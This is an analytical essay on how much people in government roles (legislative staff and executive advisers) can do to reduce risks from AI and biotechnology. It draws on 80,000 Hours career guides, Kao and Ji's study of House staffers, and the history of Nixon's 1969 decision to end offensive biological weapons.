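# How valuable government roles are for reducing risks from emerging technologies

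## Government jobs and the argument for their influence

Emerging technologies are those whose largest effects on society are still to come. Writing on catastrophic risk focuses mostly on two of them, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, especially techniques for making or altering viruses and bacteria. The feared outcomes include a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen, AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, surveillance states that nobody can remove from power, and AI systems that their developers can no longer control. People who want to make such outcomes less likely are often advised to work in government, on the grounds that a few officials there shape decisions with very large effects.

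The fullest statement of that case is *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023) by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. Like most of the literature, the article concerns AI and the US federal government, but much of its reasoning would apply equally to biosecurity officials.

### What governments can do that others cannot

Governments can make binding rules, while a company can decide only what it builds and sells itself, and a charity can publish research or campaign but can't force companies to change. For example, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can stop American firms from selling advanced AI chips to foreign buyers. Governments also spend far more than any charity. The US federal budget is about $6 trillion a year, of which roughly $200 billion goes to research and development. Governments negotiate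 treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989 and brought steep cuts in the gases that destroy the ozone layer. Their intelligence agencies collect secret information about foreign weapons and technology, which only people with a security clearance may read.

80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a November 2025 guide to the institutions that make AI policy, distinguishes formal from informal powers. A formal power is a legal authority, such as the authority to fund research, regulate a company or take it to court, and comes mainly from statutes and presidential orders. Informal powers are coordination, argument and the ability to put a subject on the agenda. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, has little formal power, but it convened other agencies to work on AI risk frameworks and evaluation methods. This helped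 shape how those agencies used money that the Office did not control. An office's informal influence is much harder to see from outside than its legal authority, which anyone can look up, so it is difficult for a job-seeker to judge how valuable a post is.

### Who works there

Six kinds of role come up repeatedly in the advice.

- Legislative staff work for a member of a legislature or for one of its committees, where they research, draft and negotiate law. In the US Congress, aides in a member's personal office juggle many subjects, while committee aides specialise and do more of the writing of bills. Nearly all of them work for one party.
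- A political appointee is an official whom the elected leadership chooses, and who usually leaves when that leadership does. A US administration has about 4,000. They set the direction of agencies, and the job almost always requires ties to the party in power.
- A career civil servant is a permanent official who gets the job on merit and serves successive governments. In the United States some 7,000 posts at the top of this workforce form the Senior Executive Service, the layer just below the appointees.
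- A programme manager selects and oversees research that the government pays for. At DARPA and IARPA, the advanced research agencies of the US military and the intelligence services, one manager often has charge of more than $10 million a year.
- A technical tester examines a product for dangerous properties, such as an AI model's ability to help with a biological weapon. The best-known employers for AI are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).
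- A temporary fellow joins a congressional office or an agency for a limited period. Some programmes, among them the Horizon and TechCongress fellowships, pay the salaries of the people they place in Congress. Fellowships also let a newcomer bypass much of the slow federal hiring process.

### The argument in six premises

Three terms make the argument easier to state. Leverage is how much one person in a role can change outcomes, relative to the effort they put in. Discretion is an official's room to choose among actions that the law and their superiors both allow. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with a person in the role and what would have happened without them. For example, an official's approval of a billion-dollar programme has no counterfactual impact if anyone else in the post would have approved the same programme at the same time.

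80,000 Hours does not lay the case out as a list of premises, but its guides assert or assume each of the following:

1. Governments hold powers over risky technologies that nobody else holds.
2. Few officials work on any one question.
3. Those officials have discretion.
4. Another person in the post would have done worse.
5. The results last.
6. The official can tell which changes reduce risk.

The argument needs all six premises to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, all six would be true only about a quarter of the time. The premises are matters of degree and vary from post to post, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly confidence falls as premises are added. The consequences also depend on which premise fails. An official who has no discretion, or whose replacement would be equally good, achieves little, but one who misjudges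 which policies are safe does damage, and the damage is greater when the policy is more powerful and durable.

Hardly anyone disputes that governments have unique powers, but the claim that few officials share them is weaker. 80,000 Hours supported it with a rough calculation, dividing the discretionary federal budget of about $1.7 trillion by the number of people at each level. This gave around $700,000 a year for every federal employee outside the Postal Service and $425 million for every political appointee. 80,000 Hours called the method more of an upper bound, since it counts the same dollar several times, for the appointee, the manager and the junior official. Dozens of agencies, offices and committees have also taken up AI, so a great many people can have a say in each decision even when any one office has very few experts on the subject. In its 2019 article, 80,000 Hours acknowledged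 that one person's work usually will not have much effect on the outcome.

The main argument that officials have discretion is that elected politicians are generalists, who depend on specialists to carry out policy and to tell them what their priorities should be. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees whom 80,000 Hours interviewed could give an example of a large effect they had had, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars or redirecting billions. 80,000 Hours could not check these stories. The original research was also small. The 80,000 Hours announcement of the article listed three senior officials, three federal employees in science and technology and three congressional staffers, along with several outside advisers and researchers. People who have stayed and risen in government are also the most likely to have such stories and to believe them. The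 employees said they rarely caused something remarkably good to happen and more often stopped a policy that would have done unintended harm, which is more persuasive because it is less flattering. If this is typical, much of an official's influence is not visible.

The case for counterfactual impact rests on a shortage of skills. Senior people in government told 80,000 Hours that they struggled to hire staff who understood AI, so someone with that knowledge can make a difference by taking a post that would otherwise go to someone without it or stay empty. But expertise in AI is separate from concern about catastrophe, and 80,000 Hours admitted that it did not know how far extra concern for AI's long-term effects leads anyone to make better decisions than a typical talented official would. The shortage argument also weakens as more people follow the advice to take these jobs.

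Whether results last depends heavily on their legal form. A statute, whether good or bad, is harder to undo than an executive decision. In his first term, for example, President Trump mainly blacklisted particular Chinese companies such as Huawei. President Biden expanded this into restrictions on whole categories of advanced chips, and in 2025 Trump rolled the broad controls back. An official who spent three years refining those rules saw much of the work undone within months of an election.

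People in government also need good judgement to use their influence well. The US Congress passed major laws against the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, with broad public support, but deaths kept rising through 2022. The laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally produced fentanyl drove the increase. The legislators had power and had identified a real problem, but their remedy did not fit the problem as it would look two years later. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *AI policy in the US government*, uses the case as a warning about AI, where the threat may change even faster.

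### How the career advice changed

Early advice in the field leaned towards research, but research posts were very scarce. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an early description of this career path, warned that it had been very hard to enter the field as a researcher without quickly becoming one of its top 30 or so people. It suggested policy positions as one alternative.

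The 2019 article made a much stronger case for policy posts. 80,000 Hours reasoned that at least 20 senior offices would probably deal with advanced AI and that a typical entrant had about a 10 percent chance of reaching a senior role, so perhaps 200 people should set out on the path. It expected the median person to have little social impact and based its recommendation on the few who would be in the right place at the right time. It still preferred a policy job at a leading AI company to a similarly senior job in Washington, because the companies mattered more to AI development in the short run, each had fewer senior people, and moving from a company into government later looked fairly easy.

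Public interest in regulation grew after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* noted that this might open opportunities for policy, but that people in the field were still very unsure which strategies were best. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* placed AI governance and policy first among the organisation's recommended paths and moved technical safety research from first to second. There were many more jobs than before, governments looked readier to act, and companies had begun to push back against legislation. The update also argued that even if researchers found a way to make AI systems safe, somebody would probably have to ensure that every developer used it. However, the top category included governance jobs inside AI companies, so the new ranking only partly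 favoured government jobs.

The November 2025 guide largely assumed that policy work is valuable and focused on where to do it. It recommended looking for institutions with formal or informal power, and starting by building career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help people reach more influential roles later. According to the guide, a congressional internship spent largely answering telephones could be worth more at the start than a job with "AI" in the title. The guide also advised readers to be ready for policy windows, short periods in which change becomes possible. It made an exception for people who expect the decisive choices within three to five years, advising them to favour quick routes such as fellowships, congressional staff jobs and short master's degrees. It added state governments to the list of promising employers because their staffs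 are small and one capable hire can have an outsized influence.

By 2026 the emphasis had moved to carrying policies out. In its career review of that year, 80,000 Hours argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. Implementation includes getting the details right, steering a proposal between rival agencies and drafting language that holds up. This argument puts more weight on discretion than the older one did, because politicians leave the details to others. The review advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influence on AI policy, since reaching a senior post usually takes so long. It makes an exception for people who are already fairly senior or who bring substantial career capital from elsewhere. The 2023 revision of the first article had already discouraged entry-level jobs in the executive branch and suggested a law or master's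 degree as a way to start higher up. The 2026 review also rates the risk of accidentally doing harm as higher in government than on most other governance paths.

### The case for working elsewhere

The main rival view is that the same person would reduce more risk outside government, and its supporters disagree about where.

Some favour the companies that build the technology, as 80,000 Hours did in its first article. By 2024 it reported deep disagreement among the experts it had consulted, even among those with similar views of the danger. Safety, security and some governance roles at these companies might be among the best anywhere for reducing risk, while most other roles might speed up AI development before adequate safeguards exist. *Reflections on AISI*, a 2026 essay by UK AISI's chief scientist on leaving the institute, describes his earlier move there from the AI company DeepMind.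 He quit DeepMind believing he was giving up safety research to advise policymakers. He now calls that "a bad take", because he found far more room for research outside companies than he had assumed. Within days of arriving, he was helping with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. The essay is good evidence that a technical specialist can quickly gain influence over important decisions. However, it also advertises his job to potential applicants, and he says that much of the influence he describes happens behind the scenes, where outsiders cannot check it. He left to found an independent research organisation, though he gives family reasons for the move.

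Others think researchers should work outside government. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* gives the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that began studying AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers were interested. Once policymakers took an interest, its researchers testified to Congress, and its founding director went on to advise the president on technology and national security. This example supports both sides, since the ideas were developed outside government but the director then joined it. The same review also reports several experts' warning that much research on AI governance may prove useless.

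*The current bottleneck is political will*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of the French AI safety think tank CeSIA, treats research and new policy ideas as secondary. It argues that governments and companies already neglect well-known measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, because of a lack of belief among the 100 to 1,000 people whose opinions decide how hard a government tries. By its count, 40 sitting members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, and only about three had reached what the essay defines as a higher level of engagement. It also cites an estimate that US AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The author, whose organisation does this kind of advocacy, says readers should discount the argument accordingly.

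If the essay is right, it weakens the premise about discretion in particular. Even a skilled civil servant has few relevant choices to make if their minister has never taken the risk seriously. But according to the essay, a single meeting changes almost nothing, and officials have to hear a message repeatedly from several people they trust. An aide who sees the minister every day is well placed to be one of those people.

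## What legislative staff change when they write laws

Statutes usually last longer than executive decisions, so people who shape their wording can have effects that outlive an administration. In the US Congress, staff do most of that work. Senator Ted Kennedy estimated that they did 95 percent of the detailed drafting and negotiating of bills (quoted in 80,000 Hours' career review *Congressional staffing*). But staff can do nearly all the work on a bill without deciding much about it, and scholars have long disagreed about whether they have influence of their own or simply carry out their employer's wishes. *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025), a working paper, uses payroll records from the House of Representatives to investigate this question, and is the most detailed evidence available on how much individual staffers matter.

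### From idea to statute

A bill often starts with an aide who notices a problem, or hears about one from a constituent, an agency or a lobbyist, and takes it to the member. A 2015 doctoral dissertation by Sara Hagedorn, which 80,000 Hours relies on, found that even the most junior staff developed ideas and presented them to their bosses. In the early 1980s, for example, Tim Westmoreland, an aide to Representative Henry Waxman, met a researcher at the Centers for Disease Control who had spotted a cluster of fatal pneumonia cases in gay men in Los Angeles. According to 80,000 Hours, Westmoreland organised Congress's first AIDS hearing in 1982 and later helped Waxman with the Ryan White Act, which paid for the care of people with HIV.

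If the member likes the idea, personal staff research the policy, draft the text and look for support in other offices. Members who sign on to the bill by the time it is introduced are its original co-sponsors. Kao and Ji expect personal staff to have the most effect while drafting, because the text is not settled yet. An aide can choose which agency gets a new duty, how broadly to define a term and whether to set a deadline. Lobbyists sometimes provide a finished draft, which staff may modify.

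The bill then goes to a committee, where most bills die. Committee staff take the lead at this stage, organising hearings, helping choose witnesses, writing questions for members and managing the markup, the session in which the committee amends the text. Majority-party staff have more control because the committee's chair comes from their party and sets the agenda. After the 2008 financial crisis, Julie Chon, a Senate Banking Committee staffer who had spent six years in finance, chose two experts to brief senators and their aides. According to 80,000 Hours, the briefings helped make the case for strong derivatives regulation, which appeared in the draft bill shortly afterwards and became an important part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act.

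If a House committee approves the bill, leadership staff, who work for the Speaker and other party leaders, coordinate what happens on the floor. Representatives often look to these staff for guidance on how to vote. The Senate then puts the bill through a similar process, and the president signs or vetoes it.

Staff and members attach many small provisions to a large bill that Congress expects to pass anyway, such as the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the US military. Even when a law authorises spending, the Appropriations committees decide separately each year how much money to provide, and their staff have reportedly changed agency budgets by large sums.

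### Why members depend on their staff

Members have little time and usually little technical training. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, while committee staffs are roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980. Members can also draw on the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, two support agencies that *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) lists among Congress's in-house experts. But Noveck reported that expertise at Congress's three main support agencies had fallen 45 percent since the mid-1970s.

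Congress also does more of the work of making laws than most legislatures. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* points out that civil servants develop much of the policy in parliamentary systems, whereas Congress has to write the laws itself. In 2024, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision reduced the deference courts give to agencies. Noveck argues that this moved responsibility for very complex subjects from specialists in the agencies to congressional offices that were already overstretched. If she is right, it now matters more that the person drafting a technical clause understands the technology.

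Most staffers don't have time to become specialists. The average personal staffer in Kao and Ji's data earned just under $45,000 a year and stayed in Congress for a little over two years. In *Expertise Acquisition in Congress*, Fong, Lowande and Rauh (2023) matched employment records with attendance at training sessions run by three nonprofits and found that staffers were more likely to acquire expertise when their jobs were more secure. An aide who arrives already understanding AI or virology therefore has an unusual advantage.

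Because members depend on their staff, they also inherit their staff's mistakes. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed senior congressional staffers and found that they systematically misjudged the opinions of their members' constituents. Even experienced aides may also misjudge an unfamiliar technology.

Studies of former staffers who become lobbyists are harder to interpret. One that 80,000 Hours cites found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost an average of 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. 80,000 Hours takes this as a sign that serving staff are influential too, since they have the same relationship with the member. But the finding also fits the view that an aide's value comes almost entirely from access to someone more powerful. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers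 need to observe the same aide working for different members.

### How Kao and Ji isolated a staffer's effect

Staffers' names don't appear on the bills they write, so an outsider can count an office's bills but can't see whether a productive office has an energetic representative or a good team. Kao and Ji addressed this by following staffers who changed jobs. From 2.9 million House payments between 2016 and 2022, they identified about 15,000 personal staffers and 732 representatives. About 2,800 of the staffers moved between representatives' offices.

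Their basic model treats output as a sum:

*Output of an office in a quarter = the effects of all the staffers working there + the effect of the office + the effect of that quarter + error*

The office effect accounts for the representative and anything else about the office that stays constant. The quarter effect accounts for whatever raises or lowers output in all offices at once, such as the start of a new Congress.

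A move between offices provides the missing information. Suppose office A produces 10 bills a quarter and office B produces 20. An aide moves from A to B, and in the next quarter A produces 9 and B produces 24. Offices with no staff changes each produce one more bill than before, so the quarter effect is +1. Without that effect, A's output would have fallen by two bills and B's would have risen by three, which suggests that the aide is worth between two and three bills a quarter. The gap between the two estimates is error, which the model reduces by fitting thousands of moves at once.

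Once they had estimates for everyone, Kao and Ji could divide the gap between offices with above-median and below-median output into a part due to staff and a part due to the offices themselves. Suppose the staff effects add up to 9 bills in office B and 4 in office A, while the office effects are 11 and 6. The total gap is 10 bills, and staff account for 5 of them, so the staff share is 50 percent.

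The effect of staff could be overstated if good aides move to offices that were about to become more productive anyway. Kao and Ji checked for this by tracking output before and after each staffer's first move. They estimated the effects from odd-numbered quarters and tested them on even-numbered ones, so that the same chance fluctuation could not affect both the estimate and the test. They found no sign of change before the move. Output changed in the quarter when the staffer arrived, and the change persisted. This is good evidence against slow trends, but the estimates could still be wrong if offices hired people just as they decided to write more bills. Kao and Ji tried to rule that out with a second method, which used events such as a representative losing an election and staff moving to other offices in the same state. It put the staff share at 85.5 percent, but so imprecisely that they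 used it only as a rough check on the direction of any bias.

When a staffer left, their effect on the office disappeared within the same quarter. Staffers apparently raise output through their own work and don't leave better habits behind, so any lasting effect would have to come through the laws themselves.

### How much of the difference comes from staff

Kao and Ji's main estimates vary with the stage a bill has reached. They also used a Bayesian method, which assumes that all staffers' effects follow the same distribution and uses data on the whole group to improve each person's estimate. Its results differ noticeably from the main estimates.

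| What Kao and Ji counted | Staff share of the gap, main method | Staff share, Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 49% | 37% |
| Bills leaving committee | 20–25% | 44% |
| Bills passing the House | 20–25% | 44% |
| Bills becoming law | about 40% | 53% |
| Legislative Effectiveness Score | about 40% | 29% |

Kao and Ji argue that staff help to produce substantial legislation as well as trivial bills. They use the Center for Effective Lawmaking's Legislative Effectiveness Score, which gives more credit the further a bill gets, with double weight for important bills and one-fifth weight for commemorative ones.

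The paper attributes the dip in the middle stages to committee staff and party politics, which take over from personal staff there. It suggests that the share rises again for laws because negotiating with the Senate and the White House takes people and connections. This is plausible, but the dip disappears under the Bayesian method. The column labels in the appendix also contradict the main text, giving 24 percent for laws and about 40 percent for bills passing the House. For "important bills", the appendix reports a staff share of only 14 percent, with a margin of error that includes zero. The evidence that staff affect the number of bills is much stronger than the evidence about which stage they affect most.

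Kao and Ji write in their abstract that staffers account for "at least 40%" of the gap in bills written. They base this on several estimates that cluster around 40 percent. These may be too low, because the main method cannot separate a staffer's work from the office's if the staffer stays with one representative throughout the period, and it credits that work to the office. When Kao and Ji added staffers who never changed office to the Bayesian model, the share rose from 37 to 63 percent. So 40 percent is a reasonable cautious estimate, but it isn't a strict minimum.

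Staffers differ greatly in how much legislation they add. Kao and Ji estimate that the average staffer adds 1.4 bills a quarter, while the median staffer adds almost none, largely because most staffers don't work on legislation. A handful are as productive as a representative. People in legislative jobs contribute three to four times as much as those in other jobs, but a chief of staff contributes less than a third as much as someone in an ordinary non-legislative job. An aide who wants to write laws could therefore contribute less after being promoted to chief of staff, although a chief of staff may influence priorities in ways that a count of bills would miss.

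### Strong staff need a strong representative

The basic model adds the contributions of staff and representatives, so a brilliant team could make up for a weak representative. Kao and Ji also fitted a more flexible model to estimate whether one can replace the other. They found that staffers within a team are good substitutes for each other, so one excellent aide can do about as much as several average ones, but that staff and representatives reinforce each other. The estimated relationship is close to what economists call Cobb-Douglas, in which the two inputs multiply.

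Suppose, for example, that an office's output is the square root of the product of its staff's strength and its representative's strength. If both have a strength of 4, output is 4. If the staff have a strength of 7 and the representative 1, the total strength is the same, but output falls to about 2.6.

Whom a skilled person works for therefore matters a great deal. But staff and offices already seem to be well matched. Kao and Ji examined about 10 million possible swaps of legislative staff between offices and found only 897 that would have left both offices better off. If strong representatives are already good at finding strong aides, a talented applicant who gets a job with one of them has probably displaced another talented applicant.

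### Where staff have the most room

Staff might also change what bills contain. Kao and Ji studied this with DW-Nominate, a method that uses recorded votes to place politicians and bills on two scales, the first of which runs from left to right. Representatives account for about 70 percent of the differences between offices on this first scale and for essentially all of the differences within each party, so they drive most of the division between the parties. Staff appear to pull the more extreme offices in a party towards the middle, but this effect was too small to distinguish from zero when Kao and Ji estimated the positions of bills in another way.

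On the second scale, staff account for about 80 percent of the differences. Kao and Ji interpret this scale as covering less partisan issues, and they advise new staffers to look for policy goals outside the usual party conflict. This would be encouraging for people who work on biosecurity or AI safety, where many questions are technical and the parties have often had no settled position. However, scholars have struggled to interpret the second scale, and Kao and Ji could use only bills that reached a recorded vote and didn't examine technology bills separately. The 80 percent therefore doesn't measure how freely a staffer can write AI policy.

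### From bills to risk

Staff can explain a large share of the gap in output between two offices but only a small share of either office's total. If two offices produced 100 and 110 bills, and their staff effects were 2 and 6, staff would explain 40 percent of the gap but less than 6 percent of either office's output. Staff could also write every bill in every office and explain none of the gap, if all the teams were equally good. Kennedy's 95 percent and Kao and Ji's 40 percent therefore don't conflict, because he was describing who does the work and they were measuring how much it matters which people do it.

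The second question is more useful for someone choosing a career, but answering it still doesn't give their counterfactual impact. Kao and Ji's estimates compare having a staffer with not having them, but the office would fill the vacancy, so the relevant comparison is with the next-best applicant.

The estimates of staffers' effects also include other people's work. Lobbyists may follow an aide from one office to the next, bringing policy ideas or even complete bills. The model counts the results as part of the aide's effect, even when a lobbyist wrote the bill and the aide may have provided little more than access to the office. Kao and Ji acknowledge that the staff share includes every connection a staffer brings along.

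Kao and Ji count each bill that an office originally co-sponsored, even if nobody in the office wrote any of it. An aide who persuades the representative to co-sponsor other people's bills would therefore look productive. The average office was credited with about 16 bills a quarter, which comes to more than 28,000 a year across 435 representatives. Kao and Ji put the output of the whole Congress at a little over 10,000, so the data must count many bills several times.

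Even a perfect count of bills would not measure whether they made anyone safer. A law that requires companies to screen orders for dangerous DNA counts the same as an equally prominent law that makes screening harder. An aide who spends a year getting a harmful clause removed might add nothing to the count. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that preventing harm was their more common contribution. If the same is true in Congress, counting bills misses much of the good that staff do.

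Kao and Ji studied only personal staff in the House. No comparable estimate exists for legislative posts on committee and leadership staffs, which 80,000 Hours recommends as the best for having an impact.

### Earlier studies

According to Kao and Ji's summary, an earlier study by Montgomery and Nyhan (2017) found that members of Congress who exchange important staffers are more similar in both legislative effectiveness and ideology. The similarity in ideology could mean that staff carry their politics from office to office, which would contradict Kao and Ji's result for the left-right scale, or that staff prefer to move between members who already resemble each other. Montgomery and Nyhan had to assume that, after adjusting for observable characteristics, staffers were distributed across offices as if at random. Kao and Ji can make a weaker assumption because they follow offices over time.

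Crosson and colleagues (2020) found that experienced staff helped new members and committee chairs make law but made no detectable difference for the average member. Kao and Ji also could not show that staffers become more productive with experience, though their estimate was imprecise. Ommundsen (2023), by contrast, found that committees with experienced staff produced more legislation. These results could all be true if experience matters most in committee work, where staff handle complicated procedure and detailed text. But Ommundsen's correlation could also arise because productive committees find it easier to keep experienced staff.

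Together, the studies suggest more strongly that some people are unusually effective than that long service makes them so. Those people also tend to leave early. Kao and Ji estimate that a staffer one standard deviation more productive than another spends about five fewer months in Congress.

### Two AI provisions and the people behind them

If staff shape laws on emerging technologies, it should be possible to find a provision and name the person who wrote it. The clause that created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is a natural place to look because its history is well documented. On 20 March 2018, Representative Elise Stefanik, who chaired a House Armed Services subcommittee, introduced a separate bill to set up the commission (Doubleday, *Stefanik aims to establish military-focused AI commission*, 2018). She expected to include it in the National Defense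 Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019 (Nextgov, *How Much Does Artificial Intelligence Threaten National Security?*, 2018). Section 1051 of that act established the NSCAI as an independent commission to review advances in AI (US Congress, *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*).

None of these documents identifies who drafted the clause. At a US Congress hearing in 2020, the chair called the NSCAI "a commission created by this committee" and credited no individual. A staffer very probably wrote the text, given how Congress works, but the public evidence doesn't show who it was or whether they influenced its substance.

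Whoever shaped the original clause helped to start a process that was still producing proposals three years later. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included an appendix of draft legislative language for Congress. Stefanik and Representative Jim Langevin later secured nearly a dozen amendments based on the commission's recommendations in the House committee's version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2022, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*. But the amendments were meant to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and it is far from obvious that this made anyone safer.

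There is better evidence of a staffer's role in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal support for AI research. The original bill, *To establish the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, and for other purposes* (US Congress), had co-sponsors from both parties and went to the House Science Committee. Axios (2023) reported that Alan McQuinn, who had handled AI for the committee's Democrats since 2019, "helped draft and negotiate" the act. The act became law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021.

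This confirms that a named committee aide worked on both the text and the deal, but it doesn't identify a clause that he wrote, or one that would have been different if someone else had held his job. Credit for such laws is also shared. The same article says that McQuinn helped draft and negotiate the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and says much the same of Richard-Duane Chambers, who worked for the Senate Commerce Committee. Chambers was by then leaving for the National Institute of Standards and Technology office that would carry out part of that law.

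The effect of McQuinn's work also depended on later decisions by other committees. The National AI Initiative Act authorised about $4.8 billion over five years for AI work at the National Science Foundation, but the Appropriations committees decided each year how much of that the agency would receive.

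## Advising leaders and preparing executive decisions

A president or minister can change policy with a signature, while a statute needs hundreds of votes. The few advisers who prepare what the leader signs may therefore have more leverage than most congressional staff. Their influence is also harder to check, and the evidence is mostly case histories. Outsiders can count bills and votes, but much of the work behind an executive decision happens in memos, meetings and phone calls that stay secret for years.

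### From question to signature

Most formal decisions go through five steps, although leaders in a hurry may skip some of them.

1. Someone raises the question. A cabinet member can simply ask for a review, but a junior adviser first has to persuade somebody senior.
2. Staff write the options. They choose which alternatives the leader will see, how to group them and which arguments to print beside each one.
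3. Agencies comment. Every department with a stake in the subject can object or ask for changes, and whoever coordinates the paper decides which to accept and which disputes to send upwards.
4. The leader chooses. Advisers can recommend an option but can't do much more.
5. Officials draft the final text, settling definitions, dates and exceptions.

Dean Ball advised the White House on AI in 2025. In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview with Statecraft, a newsletter about how government works, he said that agencies send in comments that often conflict, and "the person who adjudicates is the person who holds the pen", meaning whoever controls the draft. At the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which lacks formal power, Ball found that job titles below the top rank hardly mattered. People gained influence when colleagues expected them to say something useful in a meeting and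 to say it quickly, because the chief of staff could rarely think more than about ten days ahead. Ball also found it very useful to visit the agencies in person, as a former official had advised.

Ball also received policy memos that gave him two hours to approve a recommendation and none of the background. He regards this as proof that a "deep state" exists, though tight deadlines and poor coordination could produce the same memos. Either way, an official in that position has a right to comment but very little discretion.

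Thomas Kalil worked in the White House for sixteen years under Presidents Clinton and Obama and wrote about the experience in *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House* (2017). A policy entrepreneur is someone who works to get an idea adopted, usually without the authority to order it. Kalil's team at OSTP had a rule, "Own the paper", because whoever keeps a project's documents ends up in charge of it. The team also had a rule to solve colleagues' problems, so that they would think of the team first when they needed help.

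A third method is a thought experiment for would-be policy entrepreneurs, described in Kalil's *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*. They imagine a laptop on which any press release they write will come true, then write a headline stating the goal, some context, and a paragraph or two on what each organisation agrees to do. A release about screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would have to name an agency to set the standard, funders to require it and companies to follow it. The exercise turns a vague goal into a list of people to persuade and a specific request for each.

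In *Getting things done in large organizations*, Kalil says he and his colleagues helped launch dozens of initiatives. He mentions research programmes in robotics and advanced materials, and work with Congress to let every agency offer prizes of up to $50 million. These successes make it plausible that his methods work, but they don't show how often the same methods failed, or which initiatives another official would have launched anyway.

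### Nixon gives up biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon ended the US programme to develop biological weapons for attack. This decision is the best case for testing claims about advisers, because the government has since declassified many of the papers related to it.

In the popular version, the idea came from President Nixon. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), Nixon asked Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to look into the subject. Kissinger then ran into the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at an airport, and presented his findings to the National Security Council (NSC), where the president meets his senior foreign policy and defence officials.

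According to the documents, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird started the process when he wrote to Kissinger on 30 April 1969 asking for an immediate NSC review of chemical and biological weapons. Wampler (2001) notes in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, a collection of declassified papers, that Laird expected growing public criticism. Morton Halperin of the NSC staff backed the request a week later. Kissinger advised Nixon on 23 May to authorise a study, and five days later he issued *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, in which he asked for "the range of possible alternatives" by early September.

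An interdepartmental group chaired by Ronald Spiers, a State Department official, wrote the options paper. The paper was late, partly because the Defense Department was slow to contribute. Meanwhile, Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged Kissinger to follow a scientific advisory committee's recommendation to give up all offensive biological weapons and destroy the stocks.

The NSC staff contributed mainly by simplifying the problem. Their *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* stated that the country had no coherent policy and reduced the subject to three issues. A committee of senior officials then spent 90 minutes on the options paper on 30 October and ordered seven changes. According to the minutes, released by the Nixon Library (2019), these included sorting 11 issues into three groups and clarifying the difference between offensive and defensive research.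 The distinction mattered because Nixon was about to end offensive work and keep defensive work.

By then the Defense and State Departments largely agreed about biological weapons. On 17 November, the day before the NSC met, Spiers told the secretary of state that the department recommended supporting Laird, who wanted to keep research and testing only for defence and to guard against technological surprise. Nixon's order of 25 November, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, closely matched Laird's position.

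Laird's influence is even visible in the wording of Nixon's order. That summer, Laird had told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped chemical and biological weapons together, according to the summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The order's first point abolished the term.

Meselson certainly took part. As a government consultant in 1963, he visited the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, where an officer told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that the United States, which could afford nuclear weapons, had good reason to keep cheap weapons of mass destruction from spreading. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls that he already knew Kissinger well from Harvard and offered to write him some papers. Wampler confirms that Meselson gave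 Kissinger studies of biological weapons' high risk and limited usefulness.

However, it is hard to show that these papers changed the outcome. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists only one dated paper by Meselson from before the decision, and it is from September, four months after the review began. Meselson also says he gave Kissinger Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain*, about a deadly organism from space, and that Kissinger told him it had impressed the president. But the novel came out in May 1969, after Laird had asked for the review. Nixon would probably have made much the same decision without Meselson, because Laird, the State Department and the science adviser were all on the same side and the Vietnam War was making such weapons unpopular. Laird seems harder to replace. Kissinger's staff might have started a review without him, but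 a defence secretary who wanted to keep the weapons could have made it much harder to finish.

The case for Meselson's influence is stronger for a smaller decision a few months later. The 1969 order did not make clear whether it covered toxins, which are poisons that living things make and chemists can sometimes synthesise. By Meselson's account, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep toxins, the State Department wanted to renounce them all, and Kissinger recommended renouncing only those made by living organisms. Meselson had sent Kissinger a paper with a section on the president's credibility, which quoted an editorial writer asking how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and accept botulism. In February 1970, Nixon chose the State Department's option and renounced all toxins. Kissinger later told Meselson that the section on credibility was the only thing that had mattered.

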